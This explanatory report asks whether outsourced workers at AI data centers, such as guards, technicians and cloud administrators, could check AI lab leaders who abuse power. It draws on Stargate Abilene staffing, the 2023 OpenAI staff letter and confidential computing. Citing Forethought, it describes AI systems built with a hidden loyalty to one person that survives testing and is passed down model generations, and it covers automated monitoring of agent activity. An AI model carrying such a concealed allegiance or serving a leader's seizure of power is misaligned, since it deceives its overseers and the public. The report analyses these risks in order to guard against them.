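# Contractors and outsourced operators at AI companies as a check on their leaders

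## Why it matters who employs the remaining human staff

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI develop the most capable AI models. The labs are handing more and more of their research to these models. People still run the data centers, guard the sites and maintain the equipment, but many of them do not work for the lab. They may work for the company that operates the building, the firm that installed the servers, or a staffing agency.

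An organization's leaders can accomplish only what others are willing to do for them, and this limits what they attempt. If AI systems take over the work, that limit weakens. The people whose jobs AI cannot yet do may then be among the last who could notice a serious abuse of power and object to it, and how much they could achieve depends partly on who employs them.

### Leaders who need other people

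*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy, makes the argument most fully. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government, and a workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, stall or tell someone. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where the military took power but ended up handing government back to a more democratic regime, because discontent had spread and the country could not function without people who no longer wanted to cooperate. He adds that this dependence shapes a leader's plans from the start, since a would-be autocrat needs justifications his supporters can accept.

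A leader who can replace his human supporters with AI systems that follow his instructions no longer needs their support. Strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and the leader can later discard even the people who helped him. Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for an AI workforce that answers to one person or a small group. It also warns of AI systems with a hidden allegiance that survives testing, and of a few people keeping the strongest AI for themselves.

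A chief executive could replace a lab's human researchers with AI systems that obey him, then tell those systems to build the next generation to be secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same for its successors, until a government or an army deployed one of them. He would not need help from any human colleague, so no colleague could refuse or leak the plan. Today the same scheme would take a great deal of technical work by people, and Forethought thinks it would be very hard to carry out unnoticed.

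The argument depends largely on assumptions about future AI systems that would outperform the best human experts and be far more capable than any that existed when the report came out. Forethought does not expect these systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because lawmakers, customers and the public will press developers to build systems that obey the law. If that pressure succeeds, the AI workforce will refuse the worst orders, and human refusal will matter less. But according to the report, a rule of "follow any legal instruction" leaves gaps, since planting a hidden loyalty in a model may not be illegal. Davidson concedes in the AXRP interview that a company could get caught years later if somebody invented a better test and ran it on a stored copy of the model. As long as an executive cannot rule that out, people who might notice something odd have some value as a deterrent even if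 they never speak.

How long technicians and guards keep their leverage depends largely on when robots can do their work. Forethought assumes that AI will eventually do physical work through robots, and cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run now and could cost under $1 once factories make them in bulk. In one of its scenarios, a company automates its cognitive work first and its physical work later, and technicians and guards have leverage in between. Nobody knows how long that period will last, but the report gives reasons to think it could be short.

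### The OpenAI staff letter

To act as a check on a leader who needs their cooperation, people must also be able to withhold it together. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can carry out a coup. Each officer who dislikes the coup assumes that the others have accepted it, and speaking against it is dangerous. Employees who dislike a management decision face a much milder version of the same problem.

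OpenAI's staff managed to act together in November 2023, probably helped by a public running count of signatures. On Friday the 17th the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for being less than candid with its members, without explaining what that meant. Employees began circulating a letter that threatened to quit and join Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. About 500 people signed at first, including several executives, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and by Monday afternoon the number had passed 700. By the end of that day 747 of 770 employees had signed, while three directors still held out, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a member of the board that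 had dismissed Altman, reportedly signed (Mobile World Live, *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*). Altman had his job back within days, according to Columbia Journalism Review's chronology. Investors were also pressing the board, so the staff cannot take all the credit.

The episode shows that staff can overrule a board in support of a chief executive. OpenAI's board had the formal duty to supervise him, and employees used their power to undo its decision and restore him. Forethought recommends both strong, independent boards and continuing influence for employees as protections against a lab leader who seizes power, but in this case employees used their influence against the board. Whether or not the staff were right, anyone who counts on workers to restrain a lab's leaders has to allow for workers who admire those leaders.

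The threat was also credible for a reason that does not easily extend to contractors. Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee, so people who signed were risking very little. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* identifies that promise as the source of the staff's leverage. The letter, as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know*, refers to positions for "all OpenAI employees", which does not appear to cover a guard or technician whom another company sends to work on OpenAI's behalf.

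*Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay published by Brookings, attributes the power of AI lab staff to the scarcity of their skills. One AI technologist told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but standout researchers still receive packages of $5 million a year or more, and losing them could be fatal to a lab. Staff have used this power to oppose military contracts, ask the US securities regulator to investigate their own company, and demand better whistleblower protection. According to the essay, however, probably no single employee can stop a model's release, leaders control the budgets, and when someone resigns in protest, another person takes the job.

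### How far automation has gone

If lab staff have power because they are hard to replace, automating research reduces that power. Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI collaborates under close human direction, and that none had reached AL5.

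These numbers are soft, partly because Claude assessed its own role in the work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. According to a Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the automation level. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 paper from a Georgetown University research center, had already warned that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

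METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to unreleased results and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at close to twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, but saw signs that autonomous work could soon contribute more. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports these findings. It also reports that Anthropic could redact METR's report, and that METR acknowledged the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

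Anthropic's human staff is also changing but not disappearing. The company tripled in size in a year, and technical hiring still grew. But the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, and the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported from the same study that by August 2026 the AI agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees, but spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer. Anthropic's researchers are therefore a bottleneck for now, which gives them bargaining power.

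Employees can hardly object to AI agents' activity that none of them has read. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person, Mint reported.

Anthropic believes it is on course for one of the futures it sketched in June 2026, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while humans keep control of direction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Leaders of such a lab could choose all 100 people carefully. The people outside that group who still had to come in every day would mostly be those looking after buildings and machines.

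### The jobs that remain, and who fills them

Residual roles are the jobs, at a lab or in the facilities it depends on, that still need people after AI does most of the research. Direct employees, who are on the lab's payroll, fill some of these roles, and outsourced staff, who work for another company, fill the others. Anthropic's index cannot measure residual roles because it covers model development and relies on records from Anthropic's own offices, which contain little about a hosting company's electricians.

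Three kinds of company employ most of the remaining human staff. A host runs the data center or cloud service that a lab's computing depends on. Some hosts own everything from the building to the chips. Others, called colocation providers, supply only the building, power, cooling and security, while the customer or its supplier owns the servers. An integrator assembles, installs and repairs servers and networks for others. A staffing firm employs workers and places them at a client's site for a fee, so a technician may take daily instructions from one company and be paid by another. All of these companies may operate in one building, and two people working on the same rack of servers may have different employers, contracts and people to complain to.

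The literature on concentrated power contains little about outsourced workers. The main text of Forethought's report looks to a lab's own employees, outside auditors, rival labs and governments as checks. It comes closest to the subject in recommending "vertical disintegration", which means having separate companies handle different stages of AI production so that none controls the whole chain. In the AXRP interview, Davidson remarks that military contractors might have people, or less powerful AI systems, reviewing weapon designs and noticing obvious flaws. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary's article for Bloomberg, reports Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators would work inside a lab, but their whole job would be to look for problems, unlike a cooling engineer's. Any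 case for or against outsourced staff as a check on leadership, meaning people able to notice, report, refuse or stop a serious abuse of power by a lab's leaders, must therefore draw on evidence about other questions, such as data-center contracts, labor law and past refusals to work.

### Four conditions for a working check

A worker can act as a check on a company's leaders only if four conditions hold. The worker must know enough to recognize an abuse, be willing to act on it, have some protection when doing so, and be able to make a difference by acting.

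OpenAI's staff in 2023 had most of what employees need to act as a check on a company's leaders. They were willing to act, Microsoft's job offer protected them, and the 747 of 770 who signed the letter threatening to quit could have left the company nearly empty. But the board had not explained its charge against Altman, so many signatories were probably judging a dispute whose substance they did not know. Outsourced staff will usually have even less information, and less power too. To protect staff who report problems, Forethought calls for secure reporting channels and safeguards against retaliation, as a fallback in case other forms of transparency fail. Making sure staff know enough to recognize a problem is harder. Someone who repairs servers may handle the machines that hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and have no idea what the model is for.

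Which conditions matter most also depends on who acts. A worker who reports something needs knowledge and protection above all. She doesn't have to be hard to replace, because she relies on a regulator, court or journalist with the power to intervene. A crew that refuses to work needs less proof but more people, and it has to be hard to replace on short notice. It also faces the coordination problem that the signature count eased at OpenAI, and has no rich company promising everyone a job. When a host suspends service to a lab, the host's executives make the decision, which depends on their contract with the lab. They can cut the lab off even if none of their technicians has complained, or order the technicians to keep the machines running even if all of them would rather stop.

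## Which companies employ the people who run AI data centers

OpenAI trains and runs its models at a campus in Abilene, Texas, about 180 miles west of Dallas. The campus is the best-documented example of a lab depending on other companies' staff. It is the first site of Stargate, a program in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank have pledged up to $500 billion for AI data centers across the United States. Four companies divide the main work at Abilene, from holding the land to using the computing power, and most of them hire their own contractors.

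### From the land to the models at Abilene

Lancium, a Houston energy technology company, holds the land and came to Abilene years before Stargate existed. According to Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021), Lancium and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years on about 800 acres. Lancium later leased part of the campus to Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency company that now develops AI data centers. Crusoe is putting up eight buildings totaling about 4 million square feet. It also bought gas turbines and oversaw construction of a power plant on the site.

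Oracle, the database and cloud company, has agreed to lease the Abilene site for 15 years. It fills the buildings with servers and provides the computing to OpenAI. Keith Heyde, OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure, described the project to the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics (*Building OpenAI’s Stargate*, 2025) as "us and Oracle", with the "tech stuff" going to the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and the "shell stuff", meaning the buildings, going to Crusoe. Crusoe uses the construction company DPR, and subcontractors such as Rosendin work under DPR. Foxconn therefore seems to be the integrator at Abilene, although Heyde did not say what its people do there.

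In 2024 Oracle was negotiating to supply Elon Musk's company xAI from Abilene, but Musk chose to build his own data center in Memphis and OpenAI took the space. Oracle's technicians would have had the same employer and much the same work if xAI had taken it. Microsoft still had the exclusive right to sell cloud computing to OpenAI, so Oracle was going to lease capacity to Microsoft, which would pass it on to OpenAI. DCD understands that Stargate removed this extra step. DCD also understands that executives at Crusoe, which was already building the data center, were as surprised as everyone else to learn in January 2025 that Stargate was going ahead.

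OpenAI has "operational responsibility" for the Stargate joint venture, but DCD observed in early 2025 that Oracle appeared to be running the data center itself.

### Whose payroll the technicians and guards are on

Oracle hires technicians for Abilene directly. In early 2025 DCD found at least 35 openings for data center technicians there on Oracle's job site, and several more for night technicians. Oracle was also looking for a senior manager of data center operations, three site leads and a commissioning engineer, who tests new equipment before it goes into service. Applicants had to be willing to live within 50 miles. In November 2025 it advertised for a manager to lead the teams that build and support its data centers in the city (Oracle's *Data Center Manager* (2025)).

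Security works differently, because Oracle employs the managers and other companies employ the guards. Oracle's *Security Manager, Data Center Security Operations* advertises a post in Abilene with no direct reports but with "oversight of contracted security staff". The manager works with outside security companies on recruiting, selecting, training and keeping guards, and also handles investigations and the security budget. Oracle's *Director, Hyperscale Data Center Security Operations* (2026) advertises a more senior post in Abilene, with similar duties covering Oracle's largest sites in North America. Oracle's *Physical Security Operations Manager* (June 2026) advertises a job running alarm and incident monitoring across several campuses. That manager may also manage contract guards and acts as Oracle's contact with the police.

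A security firm pays the guards under these managers, and Oracle directs them. They protect computers that OpenAI uses, in a building that Crusoe developed on Lancium's land. If a guard noticed something wrong, the obvious people to tell would be a supervisor at the security firm or Oracle's manager, neither of whom works for OpenAI.

OpenAI also advertises jobs at Abilene, though the best-documented one is designed to be temporary. In *Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment* (2026), OpenAI seeks a senior technician with at least seven years' experience to work on site five days a week. The technician inspects network cabling, tests optical fibers, helps with installation when needed, and works with outside contractors on plans and on the standards their work must meet. OpenAI calls Abilene a "partner-operated campus" in the advertisement. Once the campus reaches a steady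 state, the technician moves on to OpenAI's future data centers.

OpenAI wanted its own expert at Abilene while contractors were installing the network, and planned to send that expert elsewhere once the work became routine. One advertisement isn't enough to tell how many people OpenAI keeps at Abilene, and Heyde told DCD that he and his team visited often before the first buildings opened. But the remaining jobs there appear to be mainly at Oracle, Crusoe and their contractors.

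Working directly for the host does not make those jobs secure. In September 2026 Oracle reportedly laid off staff at Abilene, and one is said to have found out only when their badge stopped working at the entrance. The evidence is weak. People Matters' *Oracle cuts jobs at Abilene data centre tied to OpenAI's Stargate project* relies largely on employees' Reddit posts, gives no number for Abilene, and notes that Oracle had not commented publicly.

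### Why the headcounts differ

Published figures for jobs at Abilene range from 57 to 9,000, mostly because they measure different things at different stages of the project.

The lowest figure is the number of jobs the developers guaranteed. City documents seen by Bloomberg (2025) require the project to create at least 57 full-time jobs with an average wage of $57,600 a year. Lancium's 2021 announcement gave the same number, so it probably dates from the plan for a bitcoin campus, before anyone had proposed to train AI there. The developers get an 85% discount on city property taxes for two decades, and companies negotiating such a deal have a strong reason to promise only as many jobs as they are sure to create.

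The forecasts are higher, and they rose as the project grew. The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency, expected 100 jobs from the original two buildings and 400 from all eight. Its *Project Radiance* (2025) assumes at least 50 jobs per building. Its *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for an economic development award, calls the agency's targets "intentionally conservative."

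Crusoe promised officials 357 permanent jobs, slightly more than the staff of an average Walmart Supercenter, according to *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center*, a May 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek article by Ghaffary, Ford and Chang. The number equals the original guarantee of 57 jobs plus 50 for each of the six additional buildings, which may be how Crusoe calculated it, though the article does not explain.

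Oracle's own forecasts are much higher still. In a September fact sheet, Oracle (2025) forecast nearly 1,700 long-term jobs on site, but this included a possible 600-megawatt expansion nearby. By August 2026, Oracle representatives were forecasting 1,000 long-term jobs once the project is complete, according to Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). The forecast may have fallen because OpenAI decided not to expand further at Abilene, a decision People Matters mentions, but Oracle has not confirmed this explanation.

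The headcounts in the thousands are for construction workers. Crusoe had more than 1,000 on site in January 2025, and Oracle counted more than 6,400 a day that September. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, a TIME investigation published in June (Chow, 2026), cites Oracle's figure that some 8,000 people had worked a total of 20 million hours at the first campus, an average of 2,500 hours each, or somewhat more than a year of full-time work. The 8,000 includes everyone who had ever worked there, many of whom had presumably left by then. The 9,000 jobs that Oracle's representatives mentioned in August are also in construction.

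Construction workers mostly fall outside residual roles, because they leave when the buildings are finished. But when Oracle counted those 6,400 daily workers at Abilene, OpenAI was already running models in one building while crews worked on the other seven. Oracle's June 2026 advertisement for a security operations manager describes campuses being built and operated at the same time, with temporary systems, frequent handoffs and many alarms. Thousands of people employed by contractors can be near a lab's working computers during this phase, so a count of people who might notice something odd should probably include them.

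Injuries on the site also show how far the contracts can separate a worker from the lab. Chow reports that a federal regulator issued a $5,674 safety penalty against DPR, then withdrew it in a settlement, and reduced a subcontractor's penalty from $21,000 to $13,000. A delivery driver sued DPR. A truck driver hurt at a second Stargate site in the area sued two other contractors, Kiewit and MMR. None of these penalties or lawsuits targeted Oracle or OpenAI. Regulators and injured workers pursued the companies at the bottom of the chain because those companies employed the crews or directed the work. Chow writes that responsibility for safety gets diffused down the chain. Some of the workers he interviewed had signed non-disclosure agreements.

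Even the highest forecast for permanent staff is small for a campus with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. With 1,000 permanent jobs, there would be one person for every 1.2 megawatts, and with 357, about one for every 3.4 megawatts. But if a lab shrank to 100 people, as in one of the futures Anthropic has sketched, Oracle's estimate of 1,000 jobs at this one campus would be ten times the lab's entire staff.

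These forecasts do not show who would employ these people. The development agency's term "direct jobs" can mislead, because in economic development it means jobs at the project itself, as opposed to jobs that its spending supports in local shops and restaurants. A security firm's guard at Abilene would presumably hold a "direct job" without being an employee of Oracle or OpenAI.

### Renting from several hosts or owning the site

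OpenAI buys computing from many companies, so the people who run its machines have many employers. By November 2025 it had agreed to spend $300 billion with Oracle over five years, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon's cloud business and $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. It also had a contract with Google to use Google's own chips. DCD adds that some of this work may be passed on to CoreWeave's data centers, so outsiders cannot easily tell which company is doing which work.

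Core Scientific is converting a bitcoin mining center it owns north of Dallas for AI. It leases the site to CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI. Heyde of OpenAI said of this arrangement, "Our interactions are with CoreWeave." A Core Scientific electrician there would be two contracts away from OpenAI, whose infrastructure team would not normally deal with the electrician's managers.

The local companies also vary by site, even where Oracle is the host. Oracle lists the developer Vantage and the power company VoltaGrid as its partners in Shackelford County, Texas, and STACK Infrastructure and Orion Digital Infrastructure in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. It expects more than 1,600 permanent jobs at the Texas site and more than 1,500 in New Mexico. On-site gas-fired plants will power both campuses, so each will need people to run a small power station as well as a data center.

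Some companies that host AI data centers abroad have close ties to a government. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 leads a project for OpenAI's Stargate that could reach 5 gigawatts. G42's chair and controlling shareholder, Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. A G42 engineer would be independent of OpenAI's leaders but could hardly see the local government as a neutral party to report concerns to.

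Other labs have gone further toward having their own sites. Musk decided against renting at Abilene because he wanted to build in Memphis, where xAI's Colossus data center uses large batteries from Tesla, another company he controls. Tesla technicians who serviced those batteries would contractually be outsourced staff, but Musk would lead both their employer and xAI. Outsourcing gives workers some distance from a lab's leaders only if their employer has different leaders.

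Meta bought roughly 1,400 acres next to the 2,250-acre site of its Hyperion data center in rural Louisiana, according to *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (Goldman, 2026). Buying land gives a company more control over what happens there, but it does not determine who will work in the buildings.

Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing, runs its own data centers but still relies on contractors. It employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to a company report that Bloomberg cites, and expected to have 791 "full-time employees and contractors" in its operating facilities in the state by the end of 2026. Oracle evidently uses contract guards even at data centers it owns. Its security manager at Abilene is responsible for guards both at those data centers and at sites that colocation providers manage for it.

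OpenAI has also shown interest in building its own data centers. Heyde told DCD that OpenAI and Stargate "both have a self-build interest in mind", and he called choosing which data centers to develop in-house the "core art" of the job. OpenAI's training sites would aim for 99.9% availability, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, instead of the 99.999% common elsewhere, which allows about five minutes. Heyde says this gives OpenAI more freedom in designing the power supply, probably because it needs less backup equipment. In March 2026, the company was still describing its own data centers as future projects.

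If OpenAI builds its own data centers, it could hire the technicians itself. A technician who saw something troubling could then use whatever reporting channels the lab gives its staff, but she would no longer have an employer with separate leaders. There may also be fewer technicians by then. Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, told DCD that today's centers "are designed around human constraints" on temperature, height and weight, and that the company wants to rethink them. He was talking about much denser and heavier equipment and didn't say that people would disappear from the buildings, but machines that no longer have to suit human bodies would be easier to hand over to robots.

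### Who usually does which job

The table lists the usual employer for the main remaining roles in a data center that a lab rents from a host. A host may divide cabling work with vendors. Oracle, for example, advertised for a *Senior Data Center Low Voltage Engineer I* to design cabling and related systems for its data centers and manage the performance of the vendors that install them.

| Role | Usual employer | Documented example |
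|---|---|---|
| Server technician | The host that owns the servers | DCD found at least 35 openings at Oracle for technicians at Abilene |
| Electrical or cooling engineer | The developer or operator of the building, or a maintenance contractor | Crusoe expected jobs for turbine operators and maintenance staff at Abilene, according to Bloomberg |
| Cabling crew | A contractor, under engineers from the host or the lab | OpenAI wanted its technician at Abilene to work with outside contractors on installation |
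| Manufacturer's repair engineer | The equipment maker, or a service firm it uses | None from Abilene; general industry practice |
| Guard | A security firm, under the host's managers | Oracle works with outside security companies to staff the guard force at its largest sites |
| Cleaner | A cleaning contractor of the host or the building's operator | None from Abilene; general industry practice |

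The contract determines how work is divided between server technicians and the manufacturer's engineers. A host's technician will often replace simple parts, while the maker of a complicated machine may insist on sending its own people to avoid having to honor a warranty after someone else's mistake. Foxconn's role at Abilene probably makes the division less clear, since it handles equipment that Oracle's technicians will later maintain.

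The employer of the electrical and cooling workers is the hardest to identify. Crusoe listed data center technicians alongside turbine operators and maintenance workers when it spoke to Bloomberg, but apparently did not specify whether it would employ them. Oracle leases the buildings, so either company could run the cooling, or they could share it, with a contractor doing the daily work. Who employs these workers determines who can dismiss them and whose rules they must follow when raising a concern.

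### How much of the work is outsourced

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), from a research and advisory company for data center operators, is the best general survey of the industry. It found that enterprises run 46% of their computing workloads in facilities or services belonging to other companies, 44% in their own data centers, and 10% in server closets and similar rooms. Outside facilities had a larger share than enterprises' own data centers for the first time in the survey's 16 years.

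These numbers cover ordinary corporate computing, such as databases and accounting systems, and are based on rough estimates by 295 respondents. Donnellan and colleagues warn that the figures do not measure the amount of computing in megawatts and probably miss many consumer services. A gigawatt campus that trains AI models would therefore barely affect them.

The survey also asks where the computing happens, not who employs the staff. "Third-party" includes cloud services, colocation and software used over the internet. If a bank owns its data center but hires every guard from a security firm, the survey would still count its workloads as in-house. If the bank moves its computing to a cloud provider, the people who run the machines are outsourced staff from the bank's point of view, though most of them may be the provider's permanent employees.

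The 46% therefore cannot be used to estimate the outsourced share at labs, and neither can the figures for Abilene. Oracle, Crusoe and the development agency do not divide their job forecasts by employer, and Microsoft counts its employees and contractors together. For Abilene, one can say only that Oracle advertises for technicians and managers, security firms supply the guards, and contractors employ most of the construction workers. OpenAI's own share of the permanent jobs is probably small, but these companies have not published enough to calculate it.

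## What outsourced staff can see and whether they can judge it

A guard at Abilene could object to an abuse of power by OpenAI's leaders only if he found out about it, and at work he sees doors, badges and visitors. Other outsourced staff see more, and access falls roughly into four levels: the building, the hardware, the cloud software that manages the hardware, and the lab's own systems. Researchers seem to have published little about what data-center workers learn about their customers, so what staff at the first two levels can see has to be inferred from their duties.

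### What each level of access reveals

Staff who run a data center's power and cooling know how much electricity the computers draw from hour to hour. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results at the same moments, so power use tends to jump up and down. Power use from answering users' questions mostly follows the time of day, so an experienced engineer might guess which of the two the computers are doing. Guards know who visited, how often, and who accompanied them. Anyone who walks through the halls can count the racks and notice new ones.

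Some abuses would show up in these quantities. If a lab's leaders told a regulator that they had stopped training, but the campus kept drawing the same power in the same pattern, the electrical staff would have reason to doubt the claim without knowing anything about the model. But the lab might be testing equipment, and staff at one campus cannot see what happens at the others. OpenAI rents computing from at least five companies, so a drop in power use in Abilene might only mean that the work had moved.

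Server technicians open the machines, so they know which chips a lab has, by type and serial number, which ones fail, and where the replacements go. Their records would help an inspector check how much computing a lab controls, or whether it had moved chips it had promised to leave in place. The records show almost nothing about what the chips are doing. A technician who pulls out a failed drive may be holding part of a model's weights, but she can't read it if the lab has encrypted the drive.

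Cloud administrators, who may never enter the data center, manage the host operating system and the hypervisor, the program that lets several customers' virtual machines share one physical computer. Both run beneath the customer's software, so unless something prevents it, whoever controls them can read the customer's memory. That memory may hold users' questions, the model's answers and the model's weights. Even administrators who never look at customer data can see how many machines each account uses, when that number changes and how much data moves between sites. If a lab rents whole servers and installs its own software on them, the cloud provider's administrators see less.

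A vendor's employee with an account on a lab's own systems may learn the most about what the lab is doing, even without knowing anything about the machines, because the account may give access to documents, code, test results or an unreleased model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for labs and regulators, distinguishes people who can only send questions to an internal model from people who can train it further and people who can reach its weights. It also recommends that labs count the people who can use versions without the usual safety filters. A contractor who questions a model sees the answers to her own questions but not what the chief executive asked it to do. Someone who prepares training data or reviews test results would have a better chance of noticing that a model favors one person, which is the hidden loyalty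 Forethought warns about.

But those are desk jobs, which AI will probably take over before repairs. If so, automation will first remove the outsourced staff who can see what a lab's models are for, leaving electricians, guards and technicians, who will see mostly quantities.

### How confidential computing hides a customer's work

Technology is also narrowing what the host's administrators can see. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, and whoever controls the computer can read it at that point. Confidential computing keeps data out of the operator's reach during the calculation as well. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the arrangement for Intel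 processors combined with Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. It works roughly like this:

1. The lab starts a virtual machine on the host's server. The Intel processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold, and it detects attempts to tamper with the memory.
2. The GPU starts up in a confidential mode.
3. The processor issues a measurement of the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU issues a report on its own state. The lab checks both remotely, a step known as attestation. The GPU releases the keys for the session only after the checks succeed.
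4. The lab's data and model weights go in. The processor and the GPU encrypt what they send each other, and GPUs that work together encrypt the traffic between them.

When a lab's work runs in a protected environment, an administrator who inspects the server from outside finds only encrypted memory and traffic. The lab could not rely on this protection without attestation, because a dishonest host could imitate the environment and collect whatever the lab sent.

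The protection is much better against an administrator logged in to the machine than against someone with physical access to it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, treats the connection between processor and GPU as untrusted, since anyone who controls the host can observe or manipulate what crosses it. Protection there depends entirely on encryption.

Sources disagree about how Nvidia's GPUs protect their own memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 protected neither its memory nor the direct links between GPUs, so data had to be routed securely through the host. The paper reports that the newer B100, from the Blackwell generation, encrypts both, but no cloud provider offered that chip in confidential mode at the time. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the hardware of both generations controls which programs may read the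 GPU's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because encryption would slow every memory access too much. The disagreement hardly matters for an administrator's access, since the hardware should block unauthorized software either way. It could matter if an attacker had the chip and a laboratory. A repair technician is unlikely to have the equipment to read the memory, which sits in the same package as the processor.

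*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a trend toward designs that give up resistance to physical attack for speed. A lab that uses them must still trust the cloud provider to secure the hardware, so the guards and technicians remain part of the lab's defenses even if they learn nothing about the work done on it.

Confidential computing prevents a host's administrators from reading customers' data. The host can still see how much power the machines use, which ones fail, when they are busy and roughly how much data they move, and it can still switch them off. How much of a check on leadership this removes is debatable, because an administrator who discovered an abuse by reading a customer's data would probably have broken the host's own rules to do so. Hospitals and banks that rent from the same host also have good reason to want this protection.

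Attestation might also help regulators. If a law required labs to send them the measurements, they could check whether a lab was running the software it had declared. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is harmless, so somebody would have to examine the program first.

### The security case for telling outsiders less

Security specialists mostly consider it a success when outsiders know little. RAND, a US research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, in May 2024. Two years later, Delaney and colleagues still cite it on the danger that somebody will copy a model's weights. The developer can't control a copy once it is outside, and whoever holds it can train away the safety measures or use it to automate their own AI research.

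In recent work, Delaney and colleagues define insider threats as employees or contractors with privileged access who misuse, steal or maliciously modify internal models, perhaps together with a foreign government or a criminal group. They note that even excellent vetting cannot eliminate the risk, and they quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which conceded that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what the company had yet achieved. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, how the lab logs their activity, how it checks backgrounds before hiring, and how many people it has flagged as potential risks. They want most of this to stay confidential, because a public description of the defenses would help a thief.

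*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities for AI security and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. The paper also calls for vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Nevo and Lahav, from the RAND report, co-wrote it. Lahav co-founded Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The ones it lists concern testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships, so the conflict probably affects the ranking of confidential computing less.

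The basic argument for limiting what outsourced staff can see is strong. Nobody can take back a stolen model, and the thief might be planning to seize power himself. A cleaner has no use for knowing which rack holds the weights, and that knowledge would be very useful to a spy who recruited the cleaner.

The drawback is that people who know nothing about the work cannot recognize an abuse of it. Measures against insiders also make curiosity look suspicious. A technician who asks what a server is for, photographs a rack or keeps a copy of a log might be preparing a theft or gathering evidence against the lab's leaders, and the people who decide how to respond work for those leaders. Delaney and colleagues ask whether labs offer confidential reporting channels for employees who believe that someone is trying to manipulate or coerce them, but a worker who suspects the chief executive needs a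 different channel.

Some safeguards mostly avoid this trade-off, because preventing theft requires a lab to keep the weights secret but requires much less secrecy about whether somebody is doing something unusual with them. Delaney and colleagues suggest requiring more than one person to authorize sensitive operations. If moving the weights takes two approvals, the second person learns about the move, and a chief executive cannot move them alone unless he can override the rule. A regulator who knew how many contractors had each kind of access would know where to start asking questions.

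### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

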